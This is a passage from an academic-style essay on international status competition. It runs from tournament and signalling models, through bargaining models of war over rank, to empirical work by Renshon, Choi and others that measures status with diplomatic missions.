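In their basic model, two workers each produce an amount that depends partly on skill, which they pay to acquire, and partly on luck. Whoever produces more gets the larger of two fixed prizes, regardless of the margin. The gap between the prizes motivates the workers, because even the loser receives the smaller one.

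Suppose each unit of output sells for $100, and luck adds or subtracts up to five units for each worker, with every amount equally likely. If the workers are otherwise evenly matched, producing one more unit raises a worker's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. A gap of $1,000 between the prizes makes that extra unit worth about $100 to him, the same as it is worth to the firm. If the range of luck doubled, an extra unit would raise his chance by only about 5 points, and the firm would need a gap of $2,000 to give him the same incentive.

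The firm can't profit by making the gap as large as possible, because workers would then invest too much in skill and a competing firm could attract them with a smaller gap. States competing for rank have no employer to limit the prize in this way, and others may not want what they produce.

Lazear and Rosen suggest that tournaments are useful where rank is easier to observe than output, as with business executives. A vice-president's pay may triple on the day he becomes president, even though his skills don't. The large salary gives him and his colleagues a reason to work hard in their junior jobs. Tournaments also have an advantage when everyone faces the same unpredictable conditions, because a recession that halves everyone's sales need not change who sold the most. According to *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, they can outperform individual contracts if this shared uncertainty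 is large enough, but individual contracts work better without it.

The same payment rule creates a reason for sabotage. In the example, a worker gains about $100 either by producing one more unit or by making his rival produce one less, though the firm gains $100 from the extra unit and loses $100 from the sabotage. A worker paid for each unit he produces would gain nothing from a colleague's failure. Lazear and Rosen's model leaves out sabotage because its workers can affect only their own output. Where people can interfere with each other's work, as participants in some laboratory tournaments do, a larger gap between prizes rewards interference as well as effort.

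### How the number of ranks changes the effort

A group can rank its members from first to last or sort them into a few broad classes. Moldovanu and colleagues studied how an organiser should do this to get the most effort from members. In their model, people differ in ability, choose how hard to work, and enter a status class based on the rank of their output. The status of a class is the number of people below it minus the number above it.

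With four people in four separate classes, the status values are 3, 1, −1 and −3. If one person stands alone above three equals, the values are 3 for the winner and −1 for each of the others. The values always add up to zero, so no arrangement can raise total status, but the choice of arrangement can change how hard people compete.

| Classes for four people | Status values | Expected total effort |
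| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone in one class | 0 for all | 0 |
| One above three | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 2.4 |
| Two above two | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 3.2 |
| Four separate ranks | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 4 |

The effort figures come from the formula of Moldovanu and colleagues, assuming that every level of ability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Four separate ranks produce the most effort because there is always another place to gain. More generally, separate ranks work best when high ability is fairly common. When it is rare, the organiser gets more effort by having a single winner and putting everyone else in one class. Many people of modest ability then have a reasonable chance at a large reward, and the occasional very able person also responds best to a large reward because he has no close competitor to push him.

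The arrangement that produces the most total effort always has exactly one person at the top. If two people share the top class, separating them makes the ablest competitors work harder, which outweighs the reduced effort of those who would have been content to share. Adding a member can reduce total effort if the organiser creates an extra place at the top, because high status becomes easier to reach, but not if the newcomer joins the bottom class.

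When states compete for rank by building weapons, a group that wanted to limit waste would apply these results in reverse, avoiding a recognised first place and putting close rivals in the same class. At Potsdam, the leaders used three separate doors so that none of them ranked first, but this equality lasted only a few minutes. A club of equal great powers could maintain it for longer, but states just outside would then have more reason to compete for admission.

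Competitors for rank often use resources on displays, which show others a quality they can't observe directly. In *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Frankel and Kartik (2026) calculate that, in their main case, such displays use up a share of the reward equal to β/(β + σ). β is the percentage by which the reward rises when others think the actor is 1 per cent better, and σ is the percentage by which the resources needed for a given display fall when the actor really is 1 per cent better. Displays use up half of the reward if both are 1, and two-thirds if β rises to 2 while σ stays at 1.

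Under the formula, the share of the rewards that is wasted stays the same regardless of the difficulty of the display or the size of the stakes. If an approved status symbol becomes twice as expensive, competitors buy a smaller version and waste as much as before. Halving the rewards of rank halves their spending, so the wasted share does not change. Frankel and Kartik find that the share does fall when there are more prizes for the same number of competitors, which is another argument for a wide top class.

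### Useful by-products and the step to violence

Some competitions for rank produce things that people value apart from the ranking. Tullock held in *The Rent-Seeking Society* that most competition creates wealth, even when it drives less efficient firms out of business. Students who study to outrank each other may still learn medicine, and the ships built in the Anglo-German naval race could also defend a coast.

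Competition leaves the states better off than a peaceful division only if each dollar they spend produces more than a dollar's worth of by-products, such as useful technology. In the example of the province, two states spent 150 over territory worth 100. If each dollar had also produced 50 cents' worth of technology, they would have recovered 75 and come out 25 ahead. But they would have been 100 ahead if they had divided the province peacefully and spent nothing.

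Tullock's model also covers only spending, not violence. The players could be buying advertisements, embassies or warships, and their spending never damages the prize or kills anyone. A state that wants rank enough to spend 75 on a navy has not necessarily decided to use it. The players in the model also cannot negotiate.

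## When concern for rank prevents a peaceful bargain

The zero-sum nature of status doesn't by itself explain why states fight over it. Territory is zero-sum too, and states have often settled who gets it without fighting. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, as Fearon points out. Many writers nevertheless argue that status causes war because it is zero-sum. *China and America*, an article in The National Interest on the danger of war between the two countries, argues that competition for status tends to be zero-sum, and that a mismatch between a state's power and its prestige is a potent source of conflict. Those who blame war on the zero-sum nature of rank still have to explain why states can't settle rank peacefully, as they have often settled territory.

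In Fearon's bargaining model, A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. War is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both prefer peace if A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, so the bargaining range is *a* + *b* wide, the total cost of the war. With even odds and costs of 0.1 each, both prefer peace if A's share is between 0.4 and 0.6.

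Concern for rank could change this calculation in several ways. The versions below are illustrations built on the model, not results from Fearon's article.

### When each side minds the other's gains

Suppose each side subtracts θ times its rival's payoff from its own, where θ is the relative-payoff weight. A then values a share *x* at *x* − θ(1 − *x*), and values war at (*p* − *a*) − θ(1 − *p* − *b*). A's smallest acceptable share makes these equal. The same steps for B give the largest share it will concede, so the range runs

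from *p* − (*a* − θ*b*)/(1 + θ) to *p* + (*b* − θ*a*)/(1 + θ),

and its width is (*a* + *b*)(1 − θ)/(1 + θ).

With costs of 0.1 each, the bargaining range is 0.20 wide when θ is 0 and about 0.07 wide when θ is 0.5. It shrinks because each side now gets some satisfaction from what the war costs the other. At θ = 1 the range vanishes, since a cost that falls equally on both sides no longer matters to either.

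Even then, neither side strictly prefers war, because one split remains that both consider exactly as good as fighting. Both prefer war to every split only if θ is above 1. Each side would then be spiteful enough to give up a dollar to make its rival lose a dollar, which goes well beyond wanting to come out ahead.

A smaller θ can still contribute to a war by narrowing the range of acceptable splits, so that a smaller disagreement about the odds can prevent a bargain. If A thinks its chance of winning is 60 per cent and B thinks A's chance is 50 per cent, the disagreement narrows the range by 0.10. The two can still find a split if the range was 0.20 wide, but not if it was 0.07.

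Rivalry also makes the side that suffers less from war more demanding. Suppose the odds are even, θ is 0.5, and war costs A 0.02 and B 0.18. A then insists on about 0.55 of the prize, more than the 0.5 it would win on average by fighting, because war would hurt B much more. Without the rivalry, A would accept 0.48.

### When victory transfers rank

Suppose instead that winning the war raises the victor's status by an amount worth *v* and lowers the loser's by the same amount, while a treaty leaves the ranking alone. In a war, A gains *v* with probability *p* and loses it with probability 1 − *p*, for an average of (2*p* − 1)*v*. B's average is the negative of this. A therefore needs (2*p* − 1)*v* more from a treaty than before, and B will concede exactly that much more to avoid fighting. The range shifts, but its width is still *a* + *b*.

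If the odds are even, the range doesn't move. Each side is as likely to gain the rank as to lose it, so both sides prefer the same splits to war whether *v* is 0.3 or 30. This purely zero-sum contest for status makes peace no harder to reach, provided that the two sides agree on the odds and neither likes gambling for its own sake.

Bargaining can fail when one side is much stronger, because the bargaining range can lie entirely above the value of the prize. Suppose A has a 90 per cent chance of winning, *v* is 0.3 and war costs each side 0.05. A will accept nothing less than 1.09 (0.9 + 0.24 − 0.05). B would concede up to 1.19 to avoid the war, but the whole prize is worth only 1.

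B can solve this by adding something to the prize. If B hands over the whole prize and also publicly recognises A's higher rank, the recognition is worth 0.15 to A and lowers B's payoff by the same amount. A then gets 1.15, which is more than the 1.09 it expects from war, and B gets −0.15, which is better than the −0.19 it expects. Money would also work if A would accept it in place of rank.

These numbers depend on a lopsided contest. If A's chance of winning were only 60 per cent, A would demand more than the whole prize only if *v* exceeded 2.25, more than twice the prize's value. But a lopsided war should also change the ranking least, because everyone expects the result.

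Suppose that the change in A's status depends on what onlookers expected. A victory raises A's status by 0.6 times the chance of defeat they had given it, and a defeat lowers it by 0.6 times the chance of victory they had given it. If onlookers know that A has a 90 per cent chance of winning, victory raises its status by 0.06 and defeat lowers it by 0.54. The average change is zero, so the bargaining range does not move. The transfer is 0.3 either way only if onlookers think the contest is even. So in this version A demands more than the whole prize only when other states underrate it, as a state with a status deficit believes they do.

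### When fighting itself earns rank

Onlookers may also admire a state for fighting, whether or not it wins. Barnhart, in Levy and colleagues, suggests one reason is that conflict can show not only a state's strength but also how it sees itself and how much it is willing to sacrifice for higher status.

Let this admiration be worth *s* to A. War is now worth *p* − *a* + *s* to A and the same as before to B, so the range narrows to *a* + *b* − *s*. With costs of 0.1 each and *s* at 0.25, A will accept no less than *p* + 0.15, while B will concede at most *p* + 0.10. No split satisfies both, even though they agree about the odds and can divide the prize however they like. A payment from B would not help, because the two together gain more from war than from peace.

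Fearon's closest match to this is his exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake, though here the enjoyment comes from an audience. The condition for war (*s* greater than *a* + *b*) doesn't include the size of the prize, so it can hold for a worthless islet as easily as for a rich province.

In this version, the war happens because A gains status by fighting without B losing any. If A's new status came at B's expense, B would lose *s* by fighting and would concede *s* more to avoid it, so the width would return to *a* + *b*. Other states may well lose rank when A rises, but they take no part in the bargain. This version assumes that onlookers reward fighting, which is an empirical question.

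| How rank enters the bargain | Width of the range | When both sides can't prefer a split to war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each side minds the other's gains | (*a* + *b*)(1 − θ)/(1 + θ) | θ is 1 or more |
| Victory takes rank from the loser | *a* + *b* | A needs more than the whole prize, and B can add neither money nor recognition |
| Fighting earns A rank from onlookers | *a* + *b* − *s* | *s* is at least *a* + *b* |

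The common claim is therefore too simple. In the first case, the damage comes from how much each side dislikes the other's gains. In the second, it comes from a limit on what B can hand over. In the third, it comes from outsiders who reward fighting but give nothing comparable for a settlement.

### Unclear hierarchies

All of this assumes that both sides know their relative rank. Wohlforth's *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009) argues that they often don't, and that concern for status becomes dangerous when they don't. When the leading powers have similar capabilities, it is unclear who ranks above whom, more of them are dissatisfied, and they clash more often. The others have less reason to contest the order when one state is far ahead, so Wohlforth concludes that a single dominant power favours peace among the great powers. He expects a return to two or more equals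 to make war more likely, even between states with little material cause to fight.

The bargaining model gives some support to this argument. Suppose that A puts its chance of winning at 55 per cent, B puts A's chance at 45 per cent, and war costs each side 0.1. If only the prize is at stake, the range is still 0.10 wide. If victory also transfers rank worth 0.6, A insists on at least 0.51 and B will concede no more than 0.49, so they fight. In general, when A is more optimistic than B by an amount *g*, the width is

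*a* + *b* − *g*(1 + 2*v*).

Rank that passes from loser to winner thus doesn't shrink the bargaining range when the two sides agree about the odds, but it increases the effect of any disagreement. This increase is the best argument for the zero-sum claim, though it isn't specific to rank, because a more valuable province would do the same.

Near-equals may also fight for reasons unconnected with rank. Fearon discusses the historian Geoffrey Blainey's argument that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Such disagreements should be most common between near-equals. A large gap in capabilities makes clear both which state ranks higher and which would win a war, so evidence that great powers fight less under a dominant state would fit both explanations.

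Researchers have had trouble separating status from power. Paul, Larson and Wohlforth write in *Status in World Politics* that scholars long neglected status, with theories of shifting power the one partial exception. Yet Levy observes (in Levy and colleagues) that scholars of power transitions found dissatisfaction extremely hard to measure, so they focused mostly on power. The most useful cases for testing Wohlforth's argument would be states with similar armies that accept an order of precedence among themselves. If he is right, they should fight less than equally matched states that don't.

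The nineteenth century offers evidence that unclear rankings need not prevent cooperation or lead to conflict. According to *Great power management and ambiguous order in nineteenth century international society*, the leading states' practice of jointly keeping order, known as great power management, had a "golden age" when views about which states counted as great powers were more fluid than scholars usually assume. This doesn't refute Wohlforth, because states may find it easier to live with uncertainty about which of them are great powers than with uncertainty about which one leads.

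### The status dilemma

States might clash even when all of them are content with their rank. *Status Dilemmas and Interstate Conflict* (Wohlforth 2014) calls this a status dilemma, by analogy with the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. States signal the rank they claim, and others can misread those signals. China presents itself as both a great power second to none and a poor developing country, while American officials describe the United States as both the indispensable leader and an equal partner. Each government tells different audiences different things, so neither can be sure what the other wants.

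The invented states of Arden and Boren show how this leads to trouble. Arden is the leading naval power, and Boren is content with second place. Boren buys a large flagship to stay ahead of a third state, Corda, but Arden can't tell whether this is a bid for first place. Arden could certainly defeat such a bid by spending $5 billion on new ships. If it ignored a real bid, it would lose rank that it values at $20 billion. It therefore builds the ships if it thinks the chance of a real bid is above 25 per cent. Boren then has to guess whether the new ships are meant to protect Arden's place or to push Boren down, and faces a similar choice.

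If Boren says it is content with second place, Arden has little reason to believe it, because a state planning a bid for first place would say the same thing. This is Fearon's problem of private information and incentives to bluff, applied to ambitions for rank. An agreed order of precedence would help if both states really are content, because each could see that the other was keeping to its place. If Boren secretly wants to be first, the same agreement would give it a definite ranking to overturn.

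### Why rank is hard to grant

A government can secretly pay a rival or promise not to oppose it elsewhere, but it can't secretly give the rival rank, because a private note accepting the rival's superiority wouldn't change the beliefs that other states share.

Public recognition is a loss for the state that gives it. An article on E-International Relations, a website about international politics, describes a common belief among scholars and policymakers that a state undermines its own position when it recognises another's. That loss alone doesn't rule out a deal. In the example where victory transferred rank, B lost 0.15 by granting recognition but would have lost more by fighting.

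A bigger obstacle arises if recognition makes A stronger in later disputes. Powell shows that bargaining can fail when power shifts quickly and substantially, because the side that gains power cannot commit itself to forgo using it. Suppose a province yields 1 a year for ten years. A war would cost each side 0.5, and the winner would take all the remaining income. At even odds, fighting now is worth 4.5 to B. A refuses to settle without recognition as the leading power, and recognition would bring it allies who raise its chance of winning any later war to 90 per cent.

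Even if B keeps all of the first year's income, A can threaten war in the second year. That war would be worth 7.6 to A (90 per cent of 9, less 0.5), so B could keep at most 1.4 of the remaining 9. B therefore gets at most 2.4 in total by granting recognition, and it prefers to fight now. The problem is that higher rank would bring A allies and improve its odds in a later war. If the title brought no allies, the odds would stay the same and B could grant it without this fear.

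Powell argues that states could use a lottery to settle a dispute over a prize they cannot divide. If two states would fight over a throne and one of them has a 60 per cent chance of winning, both do better to draw lots at the same odds and avoid the losses of war. He compares this to parties in a contract dispute who prefer binding arbitration to an expensive trial. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who used lotteries to share out construction contracts. In Powell's view, states can't do the same because the loser can refuse to accept the result.

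Rank also depends on what other states believe. Drawing lots can assign a throne or a contract, but it gives other states no reason to think more highly of the winner. A battle at least gives them information about the two armies. Even if both rivals always kept their promises, they couldn't guarantee how other states would see them.

### Titles, seats and ceremonies

But along with beliefs about who is strongest, status includes titles, seats and ceremonies, which governments can hand out in small amounts. MacDonald and Parent, in *The Status of Status in World Politics*, argue that the usual definition of status contains a hidden contradiction between standing and membership, and that scholars may be overlooking ways status helps states avoid conflict. A state that cannot have first place may still accept membership in the leading group, which existing members can offer without giving up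 their own seats.

Rights offer another way to divide status. *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* describes accommodation as signalling to a state that its claims to stratified rights are valid. These rights depend on a state's place in the hierarchy. A government can accept some of these claims and refuse others. For example, France could have consulted Germany over Morocco in 1905, which would have acknowledged Germany's claim to a say without giving it any land. Two rivals could also take turns chairing an organisation, or one could host it while the other leads it.

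This is a strong objection to treating rank as indivisible in general, but it is weaker when both states want to be the single leading power, since committee seats can't give either state that position. Powell cites Stacie Goddard's argument that whether a territory seems indivisible depends on how the two sides justify their claims while they bargain. The same could be true of rank. A government that has told its public that it is the rightful leader will find it harder to defend accepting a council seat than one that has asked for "a place among the leading powers."

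Titles also work only if onlookers respect them. If onlookers think more of a state that has fought than of one that has been given a chair, offering A more chairs won't change A's reason to fight.

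## Whether states ranked below their power start more conflicts

If a shortfall in rank makes states more willing to fight, states whose recognition lags behind their power should start more conflicts than equally powerful states that get the recognition they expect. For half a century, researchers have tested this against records of wars and disputes. Most have measured recognition by which governments keep embassies in which countries.

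### Status inconsistency

The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung set out the hypothesis in his 1964 article *A Structural Theory of Aggression*. People and states rank on several scales at once, such as wealth, military strength and prestige. Galtung argued that aggression is most likely to come from those who rank high on some scales and low on others, a condition researchers call status inconsistency. A state at the bottom of every scale has no means of attack and one at the top has little to complain about, but a strong state that others slight has both the means and a grievance.

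In the 1970s Michael Wallace, Manus Midlarsky and others tested the idea on states. They usually compared a state's capabilities with its diplomatic importance, which J. David Singer and Melvin Small had measured in 1966 by counting the missions it received from other governments. A country with a large army but few foreign embassies in its capital counted as status-inconsistent.

The studies reached different results. Renshon wrote in the introduction to *Fighting for Status* that this research had laid an excellent foundation but had not yet produced concrete, replicable findings. One reason is that the researchers were not all testing the same claim. Wallace related the amount of status inconsistency among all states to the amount of war among them. James Lee Ray studied European states' involvement in wars between 1816 and 1970, and Charles Gochman studied conflict among major powers.

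These choices matter because Galtung's hypothesis is about who attacks. Suppose one state on a continent industrialises quickly, its recognition lags, and its worried neighbours attack it. Inconsistency and war have then risen together, although the attackers had no grievance about rank. Counting involvement in wars doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't distinguish victims from attackers.

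Renshon therefore studied which states initiate conflicts. He also explained their behaviour differently. Barnhart points out in Levy and colleagues that older accounts relied on frustration and anger, whereas Renshon argues that under-recognised states fight because it often makes strategic sense.

### From embassies to a ranking

Renshon (2016), in *Status Deficits and War*, used diplomatic data that begin in 1817. Counting the missions a state receives gives a mission from Togo the same weight as one from the United States. Renshon says earlier scholars probably did not believe the two were equal but had no way to weight them. Weighting a mission by the sender's status requires already knowing that status.

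Google had solved the same problem for web pages with an algorithm called PageRank, which calculates all the scores together. In its simplest form, each state divides its own score equally among the states to which it sends missions, and its score is the total of what it receives:

*s*(*j*) = sum of *s*(*i*)/*m*(*i*) over every state *i* that sends a mission to *j*,

where *m*(*i*) is the number of missions that *i* sends. The full algorithm also gives every state a small equal amount. Five invented states show the effect of the weighting.

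| State | Sends missions to | Missions received | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arden | Boren, Corda | 4 | 8 |
| Boren | Arden, Elland | 1 | 4 |
| Corda | Arden | 1 | 4 |
| Elland | Arden, Dorran | 1 | 2 |
| Dorran | Arden | 1 | 1 |

Four of the states receive one mission each, so counting missions would rank them equally. But Corda's mission comes from Arden, which passes on half of its 8 points, while Dorran's comes from Elland, which has only 2 points to divide.

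O'Neill doubts that the weighting follows from the definition of status, since a simple count already adds up the views of the whole community. Renshon replies that high-status actors are better able to confer status on others. He seems right, but the weighted ranking can still go badly wrong. Trager, reviewing the book, points out that the ranking for 1817 puts Bavaria first and England fifth. Bavaria could barely maintain its independence and had hardly taken part in the Congress of Vienna two years earlier. A senior Austrian official at the congress thought England could have imposed its will on Europe. The small German states exchanged many missions with one another, and Trager asks whether an algorithm can tell a dense cluster of minor states from a circle of great powers.

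Renshon calculates the status deficit as the difference between this rank and the state's rank in material capabilities. Power is a reasonable guide to the rank a rising state thinks it deserves, but a declining state may think it still deserves the rank it held a generation ago. Its measured deficit could then be zero even though its leaders feel badly slighted.

### Finding the reference group

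Dorran's government may not care how it compares with distant states. Renshon assumes that governments have limited resources for diplomacy and spend them mostly on their peers, so the pattern of diplomatic missions shows who those peers are. He finds these peer groups with community-detection algorithms, which identify sets of states with more ties to each other than would be expected by chance.

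The standard algorithms, including several that he cites, use the number of ties each state has to estimate how many ties any two states would share by chance. Suppose a network has 100 ties, and two of its states have 10 and 6. If the ties fell at random, the expected number between those two would be 10 × 6/(2 × 100), or 0.3. An actual tie between them exceeds that by 0.7, which favours putting them in the same group. The algorithms search for the grouping with the largest total excess within groups.

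A state's status deficit can depend greatly on which states it is compared with. A state that ranks fifth in the world in both power and status has no global deficit. But if its group includes none of the four stronger states and three of the four with higher status, it ranks first in the group in power and fourth in status, which is a local deficit of three places.

Renshon found that deficits within these local groups predict conflict better than deficits in the worldwide ranking. This supports his view that "status is local", but the groups are questionable. The algorithm puts Prussia among the German states and ranks it fifth there, below smaller neighbours. Trager objects that Prussia also competed for influence with the great powers at Vienna. An earlier Prussian king, Frederick the Great, used to say that his family crest should show a monkey, because Prussia could only ape the great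 powers. The algorithm also leaves Austria out of both the German group and the European great-power group, although Austria competed in the first and was widely counted as a member of the second.

Renshon accepts much of this criticism. He says the groups look plausible for the Cold War, when they match the American and Soviet spheres of influence, but he concedes that each state can belong to only one group per year. The method therefore misses states that want to join a group that does not yet accept them, which he regards as some of the most important cases for his theory.

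The local result also has an explanation that does not involve status. A country that is fortieth in the world in power but first among its neighbours has several weaker states within reach. Only local deficits include this advantage in strength.

### How strong the association is

Renshon reports that status deficits are significantly associated with a higher probability of starting a war or a militarized interstate dispute (MID), in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. In *Fighting for Status*, the doctoral dissertation that preceded the book, Renshon (2012) described under-recognised states as "overwhelmingly more likely" than satisfied ones to start disputes at almost every level of intensity.

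"Significantly" means that chance alone would rarely produce such an association, not that dissatisfied states usually fight. If a typical state started a war once in 200 years, a state whose deficit doubled that risk would still start no war in 99 years out of 100. A deficit may therefore make a state more likely to attack without helping much to predict when it will.

Trager notes that the association is robust in each period after the First World War but absent before it. This is odd, because most scholars think states cared more about status before the war. Errors such as the ranking of Bavaria may have hidden a real effect, since random errors in a measure usually weaken its correlations. Trager suggests that a better algorithm could strengthen the results, but until one does, the prewar data don't support the association.

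Powers, another of the reviewers, points out that local deficits seem to have no effect on whether major powers initiate MIDs. Renshon compared major powers only with one another in a separate analysis and concluded that status concerns matter to them too, but Powers calls the results unstable. Renshon replies that the link between dissatisfaction and war is stronger for small states, which he thinks fits his laboratory finding that power protects people from the worst effects of a threat to their status.

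The best statistical evidence therefore comes from small states after 1918. The theory's most famous examples, imperial Germany and Russia in 1914, were great powers in the period for which Renshon found no association. His statistics give little support to the status explanation of those cases, though they do not refute it.

### Whom dissatisfied states attack

Renshon's results broadly match his prediction that dissatisfied states choose weaker opponents of similar or higher status. According to Trager's summary, satisfied states attack those below them in status, while dissatisfied states attack those of roughly equal status and pick relatively weaker opponents than satisfied states do.

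Trager suspects that the definition of a deficit could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose a dissatisfied state ranks third in power and eighth in status among ten states, and chooses its target at random. Seven of its nine possible targets are weaker than it, and seven have higher status, so it would attack a weaker state 78 per cent of the time and a higher-status state equally often. For a satisfied state that ranks eighth in power and third in status, only two of the nine are weaker and only two have higher status, so both figures would be 22 per cent.

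This objection is serious, but a researcher could answer it with the same data by comparing each state's actual targets with those available to it. In the example, the dissatisfied state would have to choose higher-status opponents clearly more than 78 per cent of the time for its choices to suggest a wish for rank. Renshon does not address the point in his reply to his reviewers.

### Power as a rival explanation

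The same problem affects the main finding. Suppose powerful states start a dispute in 10 per cent of years and weak states in 2 per cent, and recognition makes no difference to either. States with a deficit are mostly powerful, because a state ranked last in power cannot rank any lower in status. States with more recognition than their power warrants are mostly weak. A researcher comparing the two groups could find that deficits multiply the risk of conflict by up to five, even though the whole difference was due to power.

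Comparing only states of equal power removes that error. But the deficit is the difference between power and status, so among such states a larger deficit just means lower status. This kind of statistical analysis can't estimate separate effects for power, status and the gap between them, because any two of the three determine the third. It can test whether, among equally powerful states, the less recognised start more conflicts. That finding would be useful and would fit the status explanation, but it would not show that leaders were comparing their recognition with their power.

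A state's deficit can also grow because its power rises. If a state climbs from tenth to fifth in power while its embassies stay the same, its deficit grows by five places. Renshon names power transition theory, which expects war when a rising state catches up with a dominant one, as the most obvious competitor to his own. Trager observes that the statistical results do not show whether the deficit or the rise in power is responsible for the conflicts, and Renshon does not answer this in the roundtable. Levy adds that both theories could be right, since a rising state may also be angry about its rank. That is true, but a correlation that both theories predict is not evidence for one over the other.

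The most useful states for settling this would be those whose power stayed constant while other governments withdrew recognition.

### What embassies measure

A government may open an embassy because it trades with a country, has many citizens there or wants to watch a rival, and it may close one to save money. *The Determinants of Diplomatic Dyads*, a working paper on diplomatic representation, treats the placement of missions as a decision to be explained. Choi (2021), in *Where you sit matters*, argues that embassies have practical value for gathering information and symbolic value as signs of esteem. She cites China and Taiwan's competition for diplomatic partners as evidence that formal ties indicate standing.

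The number of embassies in Taipei reflects Taiwan's lack of formal recognition, but it is a poor measure of how highly other countries regard Taiwan. China refuses diplomatic relations with governments that recognise Taiwan, so a country without an embassy in Taipei may think highly of Taiwan but value its relations with China more.

Embassies can also predict conflict for reasons unrelated to status. In the same dissertation, Choi studied brokers, states that connect others with no direct ties to each other. Using data from 1817 to 2001 and regression designed for rare events, she found that brokers start more MIDs, and that a broker's position has nearly twice the marginal impact of military capability. She attributes this to leverage, because a state in the middle of the network can find support for its quarrels and learn about its opponents.

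Her finding seems to conflict with Renshon's. Roughly, he finds that states are more likely to start conflicts when they have too little diplomatic recognition for their power, while she finds that they are more likely to do so when they are well placed in the diplomatic network. Both can be true, since a state may link several groups without ranking high in its own. But anyone who uses network position to measure status has to explain why states in one kind of good position tend to be restrained while states in another tend to be aggressive.

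Duque (2018) makes a more basic objection in *Recognizing International Status*, arguing that status does not follow from attributes such as wealth and military strength. In her account, an actor gains status when it follows a club's membership rules and the club admits it. Renshon's use of embassies to measure status fits this account, because an embassy is a form of recognition, but his estimate of the rank a state *deserves* conflicts with it, because he derives that rank from capabilities alone.

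Soviet Russia in the 1920s illustrates the difference. It was a large state with few diplomatic partners for its size, so comparing its power and status ranks would show a deficit. On Duque's account, its exclusion is no surprise, because it was a revolutionary state that rejected the club's rules. If governments that reject the rules also start more conflicts, for ideological reasons or because others feel threatened by them, deficits will predict conflict even if no leader minds being excluded. Renshon's own results somewhat support the view that clubs have rules. He found that democracies and autocracies both enjoy more status than regimes that mix the two, and Powers suggests that this advantage could differ from one community to another.

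### Falling status

In the *Journal of Peace Research* in 2026, Seulah Choi argues that scholars have focused almost entirely on the mismatch between states' capabilities and the recognition they receive, and have overlooked states that see their standing decline. A government may resent losing a position even if its power never entitled it to that position.

Choi measures what she calls relational status decline, in which a state becomes less embedded across several diplomatic communities with different members. Her method groups the ties between states instead of the states. France's ties with its European neighbours can then belong to one community and its ties with West African states to another, which places France in both. This removes the restriction that put Prussia only in the German group. When Choi applied a similar method to the diplomatic network of 2005 in her dissertation,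 she found eleven broad communities, and only a few major powers belonged to many of them.

If a state has ties in five such communities and a decade later has them in only two, its status has declined on this measure, regardless of any change in its army. If two of the five shared nearly all their members, losing ties in only one of those two would lower the state's status less.

Using data on nearly 200 years of militarized interstate disputes, Choi finds that states undergoing this kind of decline are significantly more likely to start one. Her result partly answers Trager's objection because she does not subtract status from power, so a rise in power cannot automatically create the decline. It also extends the status explanation to states that would count as satisfied on a measure of status deficits.

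The order of events is harder to establish for losses of diplomatic ties than for status deficits. Governments often recall ambassadors from a state they are quarrelling with, so a loss of ties may be an early stage of the dispute it seems to predict. A coup or revolution could also lead other states to close their embassies and bring an aggressive government to power. In her dissertation, Choi found that states take cues from one another when deciding whether to end diplomatic ties, so a single quarrel might lead several states to cut ties. A stricter test would leave out ties with the eventual opponent and its allies, and check whether losses of other ties still came before the conflict.

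### Motives behind the numbers

Even a perfect measure of rank would leave the motive uncertain. A neighbour that judges a state's strength by its low rank may underestimate that strength. Even if neither cares about rank, the two may then fight because they disagree about who is likely to win, which is one of Fearon's explanations of war. The historical record would show an under-recognised state attacking a neighbour, as it would if the state had fought for status.

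Concern for a reputation for resolve could also lead states ranked below their power to start more conflicts. If others treat a strong state as a minor one, they may keep making demands on it, so it has good reason to fight over an early demand to discourage the rest. A state that is losing diplomatic partners might fight for the same reason, fearing that others will take its isolation for weakness.

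Some scholars have tried to classify motives directly. In the *Introduction* to his book, Renshon cites Richard Ned Lebow's judgement that prestige was the driving motive in 62 percent of wars since 1648. Unlike a correlation, such a count addresses motive, but it depends on judging what leaders intended, which their words seldom settle.

Researchers could use statistics to test for a status motive more directly by checking whether states start fewer conflicts after they gain formal recognition. They could compare states that gained a council seat or entry to a club, while their power and quarrels stayed much the same, with similar states that remained outside. If the recognized states then started fewer conflicts, a status motive would be the more plausible explanation. But clubs may prefer to admit states that have already become less inclined to fight.

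## Whether fighting raises a state's standing

A state that wants a higher rank has reason to fight only if it expects fighting to raise its rank. Many scholars think fighting does. Lebow (2010), in *The Past and Future of War*, describes victory in war as historically the main way to gain international standing. But few researchers have checked whether other states regard a country more highly after it has fought.

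### Renshon's finding

Renshon tested whether fighting raises a state's standing using the ranking he had used to measure status deficits, which is based on the diplomatic missions each state receives. He reports in *Status Deficits and War* that starting a conflict and winning one both bring "substantial status benefits" over the next five and ten years.

Winning a conflict seems to add little to the standing a state gains by starting it. Barnhart points out in Levy and colleagues that starting a conflict, whatever the outcome, raised a state's rank almost as much as starting one and winning it. This is odd if conflict raises rank by revealing strength, because a state that attacks and loses reveals weakness.

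Barnhart offers two possible explanations. Dissatisfied states seem to choose fights they can easily win, so the apparent benefit of starting a conflict may come from winning it. Or onlookers may learn from the decision to fight, because a state that starts a conflict shows confidence and behaves as high-ranking states do when they use their power abroad. In the Moroccan crises of 1905 and 1911, Germany threatened war without fighting, which revealed little about its army but showed that it expected other states to treat it as a world power. Renshon finds the second explanation compelling and compares it to the proposition "act like a great power until others recognize that you are one".

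If the second explanation is right, Renshon's result for starting conflicts is direct evidence that onlookers admire fighting. This matters because such admiration was enough to cause a war in one version of the bargaining model.

Powers notes that Renshon lacked the data to test whether victory raises a state's rank within its local group, which is the rank states care about most in his theory. Victory can also bring territory or influence, and other governments may then open embassies because they have more business with the victor, so a rise in the ranking doesn't necessarily show a rise in standing.

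### Ward's correction

In *Status from fighting*, Ward (2020) argues that the finding comes from an error in the statistical model. Strong and weak states may differ both in how often they start disputes and in how their diplomatic rank changes, so a researcher has to separate the effect of fighting from the effect of strength. The usual measure of strength is the Composite Index of National Capabilities (CINC), which combines military spending, troop numbers, steel production, energy use, urban population and total population.

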